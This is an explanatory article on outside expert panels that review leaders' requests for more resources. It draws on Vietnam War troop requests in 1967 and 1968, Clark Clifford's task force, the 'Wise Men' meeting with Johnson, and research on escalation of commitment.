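# Independent expert panels as a check on leaders' requests for more resources or escalation

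## What is an outside panel that reviews a leader's request for more?

An outside panel is a temporary group of senior people who examine a leader's request for more force, money or capacity before someone else decides whether to grant it. None of the members is under the leader's command. The leader may be a general who wants more divisions or a chief executive who wants another factory. In the United States, such panels are part of a much larger group of advisory committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* describes these committees as ad hoc bodies of experts, often with differing opinions and political backgrounds, who study an issue and recommend action.

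The person responsible for an effort (the requester) usually asks for more when it is going badly, or more slowly than they promised. The person with authority to grant the request (the decider) must judge it largely on reports written by the requester's staff. The requester also drafts the options. A decider who receives a modest and a large version of the same proposal will tend to compare them with each other, and may never see an option to keep the effort the same size or shrink it.

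### The 1967 troop request

In March 1967, General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, was authorized 470,366 men. On 18 March, a year before his better-known request for 206,000 more, he cabled Washington describing two larger forces. The details come from *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, a volume of the secret Defense Department history later known as the Pentagon Papers. His "minimum essential" force would add two and one-third divisions, which his staff soon calculated as 80,576 men. His "optimum" force would add four and two-thirds divisions, or roughly 200,000 men, for a total of more than 670,000.

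President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers were not prepared for figures that large. They met Westmoreland on Guam two days after the date of the cable, and the military briefings there led them to expect a small increase at most.

Calling a request the "minimum" makes anyone who offers less appear to endanger the mission. The minimum request also drew most of the attention. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told Westmoreland's command to justify the minimum force in as much detail as time allowed and the optimum force only in general terms. By July, newspapers were presenting the smaller figure as the floor. The New Zealand Press Association's *‘Risk’ Of Losing Impetus In Vietnam Without More Men* relayed a New York Times report that the Chiefs saw a high risk of losing the initiative if Johnson refused a "minimum request" for 70,000 troops. The Times reporter's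 sources added that Westmoreland had not argued for the optimum in detail, apparently because he had little hope of getting it. A request that nobody expects to be granted can still make the next one down look restrained. It is hard to say whether Westmoreland intended that, though his cable did list tasks, region by region, for the larger force.

Westmoreland's opponents also framed the options. On 24 April Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, asked the agencies to compare a Course A of at least 200,000 men with a Course B of about 10,000. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, did the same in a draft memorandum of 19 May, which the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff summarises. His Course A combined 200,000 men with a wider war outside South Vietnam, while Course B, which he recommended, allowed 30,000 at most. Westmoreland's minimum force was no longer a separate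 option.

Johnson questioned the options when he met Westmoreland and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on 27 April. He asked whether the enemy could also add divisions if the United States did, and "where does it all end?" Westmoreland estimated that the war could last five years at the existing level, three years with 565,000 men and two years with 665,000. Johnson then asked what would happen if he added nothing. Wheeler answered that momentum would die and the enemy would regain the initiative in some areas, so the war would last longer but would not be lost. Johnson asked the right questions, but the only people in the conversation with answers were two generals who supported the request, and a president has little time to check how they reached their estimates.

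The bargaining ended in Saigon in July. McNamara's staff expected him to go through the case for the minimum force and then negotiate, and the briefings he heard there only supported the programmes already under discussion. He had brought an estimate from Systems Analysis, the Pentagon office that checked the services' figures, that the military could send about 86,000 men without calling up the Reserves. After dinner on the last evening, he and Westmoreland settled on a ceiling of 525,000, which Johnson presented in August as an increase of 45,000 to 50,000. According to the Pentagon history, the political damage mobilisation would cause set that limit, not military considerations in Vietnam. The labels therefore explain little of the final number, but they help explain why so much of the argument was about how many men to add, when Johnson had also asked what would happen if he added none.

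### The parts of a panel

An outside panel includes members who do not work for the leader making the request. Katzenbach's review, by contrast, drew only on officials from the Defense and State Departments, the White House and the CIA, several of whom had positions of their own to protect. A written or spoken charter sets the panel's question, powers and deadline. It also limits the panel's evidence by determining which papers members can see and whom they can question. At the end, the panel gives the decision-maker a verdict, which may be yes, no, a smaller amount, or a first installment with the rest dependent on results.

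The wording of the question matters. Katzenbach asked the agencies about two troop levels, but also about how efficiently commanders were using the troops already in Vietnam and what the chances of negotiation were. A charter that mentioned only the troop levels would have excluded the other two subjects.

Several other bodies do work that resembles a panel's.

| Body | Who does the work | When | Usual question |
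|---|---|---|---|
| Outside panel | Senior people outside the requester's command | Before the decision on one request | Should the decider grant this, and how much of it? |
| Internal task force | The organisation's own staff | Before the decision | What are the options, and what would each take? |
| Standing regulator | Permanent officials with legal powers | Whenever the rules apply | Does this meet the rules? |
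| Auditor | Professional examiners | Usually after the money is spent | Do the accounts and claims match the records? |
| Inquiry after a failure | Judges, legislators or appointed experts | After the harm | What went wrong, and who was responsible? |

A request can follow every rule and rest on honest accounts and still be unwise, so a panel still has to judge whether it is wise, even after a clean audit or a regulator's approval. An inquiry also judges whether a decision was wise, but it does so after the outcome is known.

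American law distinguishes outside panels from internal task forces. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 does not cover a committee made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers or employees, according to the statute's text on govinfo. Marchsteiner, in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, explains that the Act generally applies once a committee includes at least one member from outside, such as a business leader or a member of the public. A committee of nineteen officials and one professor would meet that requirement, even though the professor would probably not change its conclusion.

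### Advising, publishing and blocking

A panel may have up to three powers. It may advise the decision-maker, who is free to ignore the advice. It may publish its conclusions, so that legislators, shareholders or voters learn of them. It may also block the request.

Most panels only advise. The American statute defines its committees as groups that a president or an agency sets up or uses "to obtain advice or recommendations". One reason panels lack a veto is that it would give power over the decision to people who are not accountable for the result. A president answers to voters for a troop increase, and a chief executive answers to a board for a factory, but a temporary panel disbands once its work is done. Leaders also set up most of these panels themselves and have little wish to limit their own power.

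The power to publish falls in between. A decider can still overrule a panel whose report is public, but has to explain why, and will look worse if the effort then fails. A legal opinion on the website of the American housing-finance regulator, FHFA (1994), sets out how much openness the 1972 Act requires. Committees must keep detailed minutes and announce their meetings in advance. Meetings must be open to the public unless the president or the agency head closes them on grounds that the law allows. The public can obtain committees' reports unless an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies and the government chooses to use it. A federal official must chair or attend every meeting, and may adjourn it if he or she thinks the public interest requires it. The government therefore keeps considerable control even over a committee with outside members. For a military request, where most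 of the evidence is secret, the public might see very little. Congress passed the Act after Johnson left office, so it did not govern the advice he took on his generals' requests.

### Unequal information and escalation of commitment

People set up outside panels to correct two problems. The first is that the requester knows more than the decider and can mislead the decider without lying. Before McNamara left for Saigon, Alain Enthoven, who ran Systems Analysis, warned him what a typical briefing on pacification (the effort to secure the villages) would sound like. The briefer would begin with the enemy's low morale and the falling number of incidents, skip over whether anyone was uprooting the Viet Cong's local organisation, and go on to pigs and wells. Enthoven gave McNamara questions to ask about who in the district was responsible for uprooting that organisation, what they had to do it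 with, and how they could tell whether they were succeeding.

The choice of measure can steer a decision as much as an omission can. A staff officer in Saigon told McNamara that the larger of two reinforcement options would raise offensive strength by 34 per cent and the smaller by only 4 per cent. He had left out the battalions needed to hold the borders and protect the population, which turned a moderate difference in total strength into a very large one in offensive strength. He explained this method openly, but the figure measured capacity to attack, and Johnson worried that the enemy would match the increase. Robert Komer, a White House adviser on Vietnam, had raised a more basic doubt in April, when he asked how far the request rested on inflated estimates of enemy strength.

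The most troubling case is from the spring of 1967. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, military planners argued for larger forces on the grounds that heavier attacks on North Vietnam could provoke Soviet and Chinese retaliation around the world, yet the Chiefs frequently assured Johnson and McNamara that such retaliation was unlikely. A panel with access to both the planning papers and the Chiefs would have had a fair chance of noticing the contradiction, but if it had heard only the briefings, it would have known no more than Johnson did.

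The second problem is escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, describe a decision maker who learns that an earlier choice is failing, feels she has invested too much to quit, and carries on even though the evidence suggests she should stop. Staw (1981) points out in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* that a larger commitment often does offer some chance of recovering the loss, so each setback becomes a reason to invest again. The evidence reviewed in Brockner (1992), *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, suggests that people escalate partly because they are unwilling to admit that their earlier spending was in vain. The experimental support is not uniform. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas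 of replication studies, lists one mixed and one failed replication of Staw's 1976 experiment.

Suppose a firm has spent $100 million on a plant and needs $40 million more to finish it, with an even chance that the finished plant earns $60 million and an even chance that it earns nothing. The extra $40 million would return only $30 million on average, so the firm should stop. The $100 million is gone either way and should not affect the decision. If the finished plant would instead earn $50 million on average, the firm should finish it, however badly the first stage went. A request for more after a setback can therefore be sound, and a panel has to judge it by what the additional money or troops would achieve.

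Not every request that grows fits the pattern, either. In April 1967 the Joint Chiefs decided to study a larger Reserve call-up than Westmoreland's minimum required. They reasoned that a call-up would anger the public anyway, so they should get as much as possible in return. One may dislike this reasoning, but it concerned a future consequence.

Insiders can sometimes resist escalation without outside help. McNamara had overseen the build-up in Vietnam, but in his May draft he wrote that the war was "acquiring a momentum of its own that must be stopped". The course he recommended still allowed for up to 30,000 more men.

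### What independence can mean

People call a panel independent in at least four senses, and a panel may have one kind of independence without the others. One is independence from the requester, which means that no member depends on that person for a career, a budget or information. Enthoven's office had a good deal of independence from Westmoreland but much less from McNamara, for whom it worked.

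Independence from the decider is easier to overlook, because the panel seems to serve the decider. But deciders have interests of their own. In September 1967 the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs told his colleagues that he had been asked about speeding up the new deployments, specifically what the services could do before Christmas and before 12 March 1968, the date of the New Hampshire primary. A panel member who owes a post to the president, or hopes for one, may guess which answer the president would welcome.

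Independence from the original decision is most directly relevant to escalation of commitment, because someone who never backed the effort has no past judgement to defend. But the people who understand an effort best have often been involved in it, so a panel that excludes them may need weeks to learn what they already know.

Financial independence means that no member gains or loses money from the verdict, as a supplier or an investor might. Advisory committees do not always aim for it. Marchsteiner describes their practical purpose as an exchange of ideas among experts and "affected parties", who may well have money at stake. Such stakes can be reasonable on a committee whose members have known and opposing interests, but they are harder to defend on a small panel reviewing a single request. A financially independent member may also lack one of the other three kinds of independence. For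 example, a retired statesman may owe nothing to the general, the president or any contractor and still have urged the war at the start.

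## What happened when outside advisers reviewed the 1968 request for 206,000 more troops?

In 1967 Johnson approved a ceiling of 525,000 men. Less than six months later, at the end of January 1968, North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces attacked Saigon and about thirty other cities and provincial capitals in the South during the truce for Tet, the lunar new year. A month later the White House received a request for some 206,000 more men, which would have exceeded the ceiling.

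Two groups reviewed the request in March: a task force of officials under Clark Clifford, who was just replacing McNamara as secretary of defence, and a panel of senior figures, most of them out of office, who became known as the Wise Men. On 31 March Johnson announced that he would send 13,500 support troops, cut back the bombing of North Vietnam and not run for re-election. The planned number of extra troops had fallen to its final level before the panel gave him its opinion, so the panel's influence, if it had much, was on the bombing and the offer to negotiate, though popular accounts often credit it with changing his mind.

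### A request from two generals

At first, Westmoreland did not ask for a large force. Ginsburgh (1968), a general who compiled a history of the 31 March speech for the National Security Council, reports that on 9 February Westmoreland said he would welcome reinforcements whenever they became available. Johnson's advisers took this to mean that he could use more men but was not firmly requesting them. Wheeler passed their reading on to him, but Westmoreland had already sent a stronger message. In *Telegram From the Commander, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (Westmoreland)*, Westmoreland (1968) reported that the first two phases of the enemy's campaign had failed, but also said that he desperately needed reinforcements and faced both a great opportunity and a heightened risk. Johnson sent an airborne brigade and some Marines, a total of about 10,500 men.

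The Joint Chiefs were also worried that few combat-ready troops remained in the United States, and they wanted Johnson to call up the reserves, which he had largely avoided doing since 1965. In February they recommended calling up 46,300 reservists at once and preparing 137,000 more. Charlie Company's *Troop Request*, an online history, says that Wheeler in effect ordered Westmoreland to demand more men to force a decision on the reserves. Ginsburgh's chronology does not settle this. Westmoreland sent his urgent message before Wheeler's query reached him, but Wheeler may have encouraged him earlier.

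Johnson then sent Wheeler to Saigon, who reported back at a White House breakfast on 28 February. He said Westmoreland's margin would be "paper-thin" if the enemy combined its next big attacks with pressure across the country. He roughly estimated that Westmoreland needed 108,000 men by May, 42,000 more by September and another 55,000 by the end of the year. The exact total was 206,756, which would have raised the troop ceiling to 731,756. Johnson later put the cost at $15 billion and the call-up at 400,000 men.

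Wheeler stressed the danger in Vietnam, but Westmoreland had also seen a chance to shorten the war. Westmoreland later argued that Wheeler did this deliberately, because a crisis was more likely to get the reserves called up. Westmoreland also said he had expected many of the requested troops to stay in the United States unless the war went worse than planned.

Some evidence from the time supports this. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968* describes a meeting on 26 March at which Wheeler said Westmoreland denied ever asking for 206,000 men. Wheeler said the figure was only one of several contingency packages they had discussed. But by then the figure had leaked and caused an uproar, so both generals had good reason to disown it. Westmoreland had also written of a desperate need before Wheeler left for Saigon. The two men probably had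 different aims, with Westmoreland wanting the freedom to go on the offensive and Wheeler wanting to rebuild the reserve at home. Anyone who asked only whether Vietnam needed 206,000 more men would therefore have missed Wheeler's purpose.

### Clifford's task force

On the day he heard Wheeler's report, Johnson asked Clifford to lead a review and deliver its findings by the following Monday, 4 March. The other members, according to Ginsburgh, were McNamara, Wheeler, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler, the CIA director Richard Helms, the national security adviser Walt Rostow and General Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs who now advised Johnson. All of them worked for the administration, so this was an internal task force rather than an outside panel, and Wheeler was helping to judge a request he had delivered himself. Its limited independence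 came mostly from Clifford, who had supported the war but had never run it.

In a 1969 *Foreign Affairs* article, Clifford recalled questioning the military about the request. They could not assure him that 200,000 more men would be enough, and if it wasn't, they had no way of knowing how many more they would need or when. They said the enemy could match the increase and probably would. American troops would have to carry the main burden of the fighting until the South Vietnamese were ready to take over, and nobody could tell him when that would be. When he asked for the plan to win the war, they told him there was no plan for victory in the usual sense.

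This is Clifford's own account, published after he had become known as an opponent of escalation, and the generals might have remembered the exchange differently. But notes of a meeting on 22 March record him telling Johnson that the military had not come up with a plan for victory. His questions also resemble those Johnson had put to Westmoreland and Wheeler in April 1967. Johnson had received estimates in years, which seemed to answer him, while Clifford had several days to press for the underlying assumptions.

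The task force's advice was much milder than those exchanges suggest. It recommended sending about 22,000 men and three fighter squadrons immediately. EBSCO quotes Clifford telling Johnson that the paper would meet only the needs of the next three or four months. The task force deferred its decision on the rest, about 185,000 men according to *This Day In History*, which would depend on events and on whether the South Vietnamese government improved.

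It also recommended calling up enough reservists, 262,000 by the staff's estimate, to supply the remainder if Johnson later approved it. Wheeler would therefore have got most of what he wanted even if Westmoreland had not. The members proposed a study of possible new strategic guidance but no new peace initiative. They disagreed about how much to increase the bombing. Wheeler and others wanted to mine Haiphong harbour and strike many more targets near the city, while the rest preferred a smaller increase in the spring. If Johnson had followed the report, the war would still have grown, but more slowly than the generals proposed.

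### The number falls

Within a day, Johnson was "ready to sign on" to the advice, except for the wording and timing of the announcement, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* for 5 March. He called the plan a rather basic change in strategy, since the South Vietnamese would get 20,000 more American troops and no further help until they fought harder. History News Network's *LBJ tapes released Thursday reveal an embattled president* also quotes him privately telling Rusk in early March, "I don't think we can run this war like we're running it."

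So three weeks before the panel met, Johnson had in effect postponed nine-tenths of the request without refusing it. Over the next ten days the number rose again while political support for any increase shrank. By 8 March Rostow was looking for ways to fit 20,000 more men under the old ceiling of 525,000, for example by not replacing some non-combat troops when they went home. Clifford's notes of his telephone calls that day, published in an Office of the Historian *Editorial Note*, also show that Richard Russell, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, opposed both a reserve call-up and longer enlistments. *This Day In History* recounts that the *New York Times* published the request on 10 March. Readers concluded that an army needing so many more men must have suffered a great defeat. Two days later Eugene McCarthy, a senator running against the war, nearly beat Johnson in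 the New Hampshire primary.

The government then adjusted the request to fit what it was willing to grant. Wheeler (1968), in *Telegram From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, warned Westmoreland on 12 March about the leaks and strong opposition in Congress to sending anyone else. Johnson proposed to tell critics that Westmoreland had asked for 30,000 men as soon as possible and that no more could realistically reach him in the next three to four months. Wheeler had also been told to keep Westmoreland informed about the forces available at home, so that he would not again ask for troops that did not exist. This was sensible, but it meant later requests from Saigon would reflect what Washington could supply as well as what the commander thought he needed.

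On 15 March the plan was still to send 30,000 men and 13,000 support troops. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that day's meeting quotes Clifford telling Johnson that this would bring the total in Vietnam to 579,000. The Pentagon would call up 98,000 reservists, about half of them to refill the reserve at home. Much of the discussion was about how to keep newspapers from reporting that 100,000 more men were going to Vietnam. Abe Fortas, a Supreme Court justice and close friend of Johnson's, suggested announcing the call-up in two stages. When an aide proposed telling the public that the government was taking a hard look at its Vietnam policy, Johnson objected that this would suggest the existing policy was a mistake.

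A week later, at a White House lunch on 22 March, Clifford went further and proposed sending only the support troops. He said the larger force would not arrive until summer, too late for the emergency that was supposed to justify it. He also suggested that Wheeler discuss the matter with Westmoreland in Manila. Wheeler did so, and on the morning of 26 March he told Johnson that the commanders "will settle for the 13,500 plus the Air Force squadrons". Johnson did not meet with the panel until that afternoon.

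### Who the Wise Men were

Fourteen men gathered at the State Department on the evening of 25 March. Ten were former officials or retired generals:

- Dean Acheson, secretary of state under Harry Truman
- McGeorge Bundy, Rostow's predecessor as national security adviser
- George Ball, a former under secretary of state who had long opposed the war
- Douglas Dillon, a former Treasury secretary
- Cyrus Vance, McNamara's former deputy
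- Arthur Dean, who had taken part in the negotiations over the Korean War
- John McCloy, a former high commissioner in Germany
- Robert Murphy, a former senior diplomat
- General Omar Bradley
- General Matthew Ridgway

The other four, Taylor, Fortas, Henry Cabot Lodge (an ambassador at large) and Arthur Goldberg (the ambassador to the United Nations), still held posts under Johnson or in the federal government. *“Wise Men” advise President Johnson to negotiate peace in Vietnam* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) describes a panel of nine retired advisers, which understates its size and its ties to the government.

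Several panel members had already worked on the decision. Taylor had sat on Clifford's task force. Fortas had attended the meetings on 15 and 22 March, and Bundy had joined the second to help revise the speech. Acheson, the panel's most senior member, had given Johnson his opinion over lunch on 14 March, twelve days before Johnson heard it again. He advised sending the forces needed for the next few months, then reassessing the whole war and gradually disengaging from it.

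The panel's task was loosely defined. Rostow drafted five questions for Johnson to put to it, covering troops, bombing, negotiation, leaving Vietnam altogether and how to unite the public. He kept them close to the questions that largely the same group had answered the previous November, so that Johnson could see how far their opinions had changed. The members had an evening of dinner and briefings and about three hours with Johnson the next day. They gave their judgement of the war, but they could hardly have checked the arithmetic of a troop request in that time, and there is no sign in the notes that they tried.

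Over lunch on 26 March, the panel also heard from two men who wanted the troops, Wheeler and General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy. Johnson had prepared them that morning. He asked for a factual and honest picture, neither inspirational nor gloomy, but he also told them to give the panel their "plan, hope and belief" and to stress how well the South Vietnamese army was doing. Abrams reported that only 8 of that army's 149 battalions had performed unsatisfactorily during Tet. Wheeler said that Westmoreland did not fear a general defeat with the forces he already had. That must have reassured Johnson, but it greatly weakened the case for 206,000 more men, which had rested on the claim that existing forces had very little margin.

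### The verdict and the dissents

Bundy summarised the panel's views when the meeting resumed. According to notes by Tom Johnson, a presidential aide, he said there had been a very significant shift since the group last met, when it had hoped for slow but steady progress. He used Acheson's words to give the majority view that the United States could no longer do the job it had set out to do in the time it had left, and must begin to disengage. Bundy listed Ball, Dean, Vance, Dillon and himself as sharing this view.

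Bradley, Taylor and Murphy disagreed. They thought the government should do nothing to weaken its position and should follow its commanders' advice. Fortas later sided with Taylor and Murphy and argued that it was the wrong time to make Hanoi an offer. Other members fitted neither camp. Ridgway wanted to strengthen the South Vietnamese army and begin withdrawing American forces after two years. Lodge wanted to stop the large "search and destroy" operations and use American troops as a shield while the South Vietnamese organised their own society. Bundy said of Goldberg only that he favoured an immediate end to the bombing.

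McCloy is not on the attendance list for 26 March, so thirteen members met Johnson. Bundy named six of them as wanting to disengage, one short of a majority. Ridgway also said he agreed with Bundy's summary, and Goldberg's position on bombing was closer to Acheson's than to Taylor's. Johnson thought the group was more united than Bundy's count showed. Lodge told a colleague afterwards that the president had concluded that everyone except Wheeler, Taylor, Bradley and Murphy wanted to disengage. Lodge had protested that he did not want to disengage but to use American power differently.

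The members who disagreed about the war were much closer to agreement on troops. Vance would send no more than the 13,000 support troops, and Dillon would send only what the men already in Vietnam needed. Bradley, whom Bundy had counted among the dissenters, also wanted to send only support troops. Taylor and Murphy wanted to follow the commanders' advice, but the commanders were now asking for about 13,500 troops.

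Bundy reported that the panel's dominant sentiment on reinforcements was that "the burden of proof rests with those who are urging the increase". Under that rule, Westmoreland and Wheeler would have to show that more men would make enough difference, and Johnson should refuse if the evidence fell short. Johnson had been more willing to rely on Westmoreland's judgment. That same morning he had said that he would give Westmoreland 206,000 men if Westmoreland said he needed them and the government could find them.

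According to the next sentence in the notes, Bundy said that most of the group "think there should be a substantial escalation". This contradicts what he had just said about disengaging and the burden of proof, the following sentence, in which everyone opposes extending the conflict, and what Johnson and Lodge took from the meeting. Tom Johnson or a typist probably left something out, but it is not obvious what. The missing word could be "not", which would mean most members opposed a large increase, or Bundy could have said "de-escalation", which would mean most of them wanted to shrink the war, a much stronger position.

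The State Department's editors print the sentence without comment. They quote a transcript of the recording for Taylor's remarks and Johnson's closing words, but not for Bundy's summary. The LBJ Library (2024) holds the handwritten originals of many of Tom Johnson's typed notes, and its catalogue lists a separate sixteen-page file on the meeting, *March 26, 1968*. Those papers or the recording might settle the question, but the published notes do not, so the sentence is not reliable evidence that the panel wanted escalation.

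The sharpest exchange came near the end. Fortas said the United States had never sought a military victory, only an agreement or a return to the status quo between North and South. Acheson replied that the real issue was whether military means could keep the North Vietnamese off the South Vietnamese, and he did not think they could. If he was right, a larger force would not have solved the problem. Taylor, who had heard the same briefings, said they had left him no more discouraged than before. He suspected that he and his friends were all "victims of our environment", meaning that people used to hearing bad news would notice more of it. He may have had a point, since the briefings contained enough good and bad news to support either view.

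### Johnson's response

Johnson first asked where the panel had got its information. He joked that he would get hold of the previous night's briefers as soon as the members left, but the transcript shows that he was partly serious. He said he had not heard such a picture from his own senior people and wanted to judge it for himself, though he might come to the same conclusion as the others. The next afternoon two of the briefers, George Carver of the CIA and General William DePuy, gave him a version of what they had told the panel. The panel had at least alerted him that people below the top level were describing the war differently from his senior people.

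Johnson asked the members to keep the meeting to themselves. It was an election year, and he did not want them to seem part of his policy or to feel that he was using them. The panel could therefore only advise him, and he could have ignored it with little political damage. Earlier that day he had mentioned refusing Robert Kennedy's proposal to put a commission in charge of the war.

In the last days of March the government further reduced the military side of the announcement. On 28 March the plan still included calling up 48,500 men to rebuild the reserve. On 30 March, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that day, Johnson's advisers talked him out of announcing any call-up beyond medical and other specialised support units. He said he was "worn down on it", but he still believed he would have to call up 48,000 men within a few months. Wheeler had lost, at least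 for the time being, most of the call-up that had probably been his main reason for the request.

Ginsburgh lists what Johnson announced on the evening of 31 March. The 13,500 support troops would go to Vietnam over five months, in addition to the 11,000 men he had sent in February. He limited the bombing of the North, in practice to the area south of the 20th parallel, which spared Hanoi and Haiphong. He named Averell Harriman as his representative for peace talks and offered to send American negotiators to any forum at any time. He again asked for a tax increase. At the end he said he would neither seek nor accept another term.

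### What difference the panel made

The figures under discussion changed several times in a month:

| Date in 1968 | Further troops for Vietnam | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | About 205,000, in three parts | Wheeler |
| 4 March | About 22,000, with the rest deferred | Clifford's task force |
| 12 March | 30,000 | Wheeler, reporting Johnson's plan |
| 15 March | 43,000, including support troops | Clifford |
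| 22 March | Support troops only | Clifford |
| 26 March, morning | 13,500 | Wheeler, for the commanders |
| 31 March | 13,500 | Johnson |

The panel met Johnson between the dates in the last two rows of the table, and the troop figure is the same in both. It seems unlikely that Wheeler trimmed his figure in anticipation of the meeting, even though the members had dined with officials the night before and Johnson already knew that the mood had been gloomy. Clifford had proposed the same limit on 22 March, and Wheeler was reporting what Westmoreland had accepted in Manila. The panel did not reduce the first tranche, but it may have made it harder for the generals to request a second.

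Money and politics explain the fall better. Johnson spent much of the morning of 26 March telling Wheeler and Abrams about both. He expected a deficit of more than $20 billion, perhaps $30 billion, and Congress would not pass his tax bill. He feared for the dollar and the country's gold. He would need more money, taxes, troops and spending cuts in an election year. He blamed the collapse in support for the war partly on the 206,000 figure and the people who had leaked it. A smaller request that had stayed secret might have fared better.

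The panel's influence on the bombing decision is harder to judge, though the idea of a partial halt did not come from the panel either. On 5 March Rusk had read Johnson a draft statement limiting the bombing to areas connected with the battlefield, and guessed that the pause would last about three days. Clifford proposed stopping above the 20th parallel on 22 March, and Harry McPherson, Johnson's counsel and speechwriter, sent Johnson a similar plan the next day. On 25 March Rusk gave Johnson a new version of his statement, with only a few phrases changed, and said that he had meant to discuss it with the Wise Men. Their advice on the bombing was also divided. Ball, Goldberg and Vance wanted it to stop at once, and others wanted to wait. Ball and Bradley wanted the suggestion to come from the Pope or from U Thant, the UN secretary-general. Johnson chose Rusk's and Clifford's partial halt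 and announced it himself.

Still, Johnson had not committed himself to any bombing halt when the panel met, but he did so within three days. On 28 March Rusk, Clifford, McPherson and others were working on a speech that took a hard line on the war. Clifford told them that the leaders of American business and the legal profession now saw the war as a hopeless bog. McPherson later wrote that nobody present argued for sending large numbers of fresh troops or for continuing to bomb around Hanoi. The group prepared a second draft that began with the prospects for peace, and the next morning McPherson realised that Johnson was correcting that draft.

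The timing fits the view that the panel was decisive. Clifford's claim about elite opinion would have sounded more convincing two days after Johnson had heard in person from Dean and Vance, who were lawyers, and Dillon, a banker. But Clifford had been pressing his case since at least 22 March, and Johnson had told Wheeler and Abrams on the morning of 26 March, before he met the panel, that "we must have something". Johnson also chose much less than disengagement. Washington told its ambassador in Saigon that Hanoi would most likely denounce the offer, freeing the United States to act again after a short period. Acheson wanted to begin leaving Vietnam, whereas several of the halt's planners saw it as a test that Hanoi would probably fail.

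Historians weigh these events differently. Walter Isaacson and Evan Thomas, in *The Wise Men* (1986), a group biography of Acheson and his circle, give the meeting great importance as the moment when the foreign-policy establishment abandoned the war. Herbert Schandler's *The Unmaking of a President* (1977) traces the partial bombing halt to Rusk, which fits the notes of 5 March. Larry Berman's *Lyndon Johnson's War* (1989) puts more weight on the administration's optimistic claims in 1967, which Tet discredited. In the official Joint Chiefs of Staff history, Graham Cosmas writes that Johnson and his advisers were taking tentative steps to limit the American commitment before Tet, and that the shock of the offensive led them to begin de-escalating. If Schandler, Berman and Cosmas are right, the panel reinforced a change that was already under way.

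In November 1968, Ginsburgh sent Rostow his nine volumes of narrative and documents on the speech, along with a list of questions he still could not answer, including when and why the troop package had shrunk to 13,500 and what influence the panel had had on the president.

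## Why had largely the same advisers backed the war in 1965 and 1967?

Ten of the thirteen advisers who met Johnson on 26 March 1968 had also met him the previous November, when nearly all of them supported the war. In July 1965, a few had urged him to expand it. So the advice to disengage came partly from men who had changed their minds in less than five months. A panel that reverses itself that quickly may have learned something new, or may only have heard from different people.

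| | July 1965 | 1–2 November 1967 | 25–26 March 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main briefers | Rusk, McNamara, Llewellyn Thompson, William Bundy | Wheeler, Carver | DePuy, Carver, Habib |
| What the advisers heard | A hard war with no early end | Great progress, but no enemy collapse within 15 months | An encouraging military outlook, slow pacification, dire politics in Saigon |
| Main advice | Send whatever troops the war requires | Stay, and rebuild public support | Begin to disengage, with several dissents |

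### July 1965

In early July 1965 Johnson was considering a much larger deployment of combat troops. His administration consulted a panel of five: Omar Bradley, John McCloy, Roswell Gilpatric (a former deputy secretary of defence), the chemist George Kistiakowsky and Arthur Larson, who had worked for President Eisenhower. A larger meeting followed, at which Dean Acheson, Arthur Dean and Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defence, also spoke. Of these eight, only Bradley, McCloy, Acheson and Dean belonged to the March 1968 group.

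The panel met Rusk, McNamara, Llewellyn Thompson (a former ambassador to Moscow) and William Bundy (an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge Bundy's brother). All four worked for the administration, and Rusk and McNamara had largely made the policy under discussion. The four men and the panel discussed what was at stake, whether to send more troops, bomb Hanoi and Haiphong, or go to the United Nations, and how the war was likely to develop.

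Everyone on the panel except perhaps Larson thought the stakes were very high. The members agreed with the administration that the United States could not hold Thailand if it lost South Vietnam, and they expected serious effects in Japan, India and Europe. They said the United States should therefore send whatever combat forces the war required. Several thought Johnson had been too restrained. They also urged the government to spell out the military situation and the facts that made any further increase necessary.

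Most of these advisers recommended more troops even though they did not expect a quick success. McCloy thought that blunting the enemy's monsoon offensive was very unlikely to make Hanoi negotiate, and that the situation would probably remain critical for a long time. Many of the others seemed to agree. Lovett saw no use in talking about victory when the real aim was to avoid defeat. He and John Cowles, a newspaper publisher, thought that government sources had consistently been too optimistic. Larson doubted whether a "success" would be much better than what the United States could already get by negotiating, but no other member of the panel accepted his argument.

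In *Interview II*, an oral history for Johnson's presidential library, George Ball (1971), who was under secretary of state in 1965, recalled a meeting in about the middle of that year at which the advisers told Johnson not to give an inch. Ball was appalled, and afterwards told Acheson and Dean that they reminded him of "a bunch of buzzards sitting on a fence and letting the young men die". He was speaking six years later and could not date the meeting exactly.

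Ball also recalled that he and Acheson had spent two weeks that spring working out a political settlement for South Vietnam, which the embassy in Saigon dismissed as too awkward to raise. Acheson may have been less committed to a military solution than his advice to Johnson suggested.

### November 1967

The group that met on the evening of 1 November 1967 was much closer in membership to the later one. Besides Acheson, Dean and Bradley, it included Ball, who had by then left the government. Clark Clifford, not yet a member of the government, also attended. He and Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, had agreed beforehand on whom to invite and what briefings to give them.

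General Wheeler and George Carver, the CIA's senior adviser on Vietnam, gave the briefings. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* reports that both men saw very great progress since 1965. But they said nobody could count on enough progress in the next fifteen months, about the time left in Johnson's term, to make the enemy collapse. Carver added that better officials, a real attack on corruption and a more effective South Vietnamese army could change the situation dramatically. He thought Hanoi would end the war once it decided both that the Americans would not leave as the French had in 1954 and that a workable state was emerging in Saigon.

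Rostow was impressed. He told Johnson that there was hardly a word in the briefings "that could not be given directly to the press" and suggested putting a similar presentation on television. But if the briefings contained so little that reporters could not be told, Johnson's advisers were basing their private judgement largely on the public case for the war.

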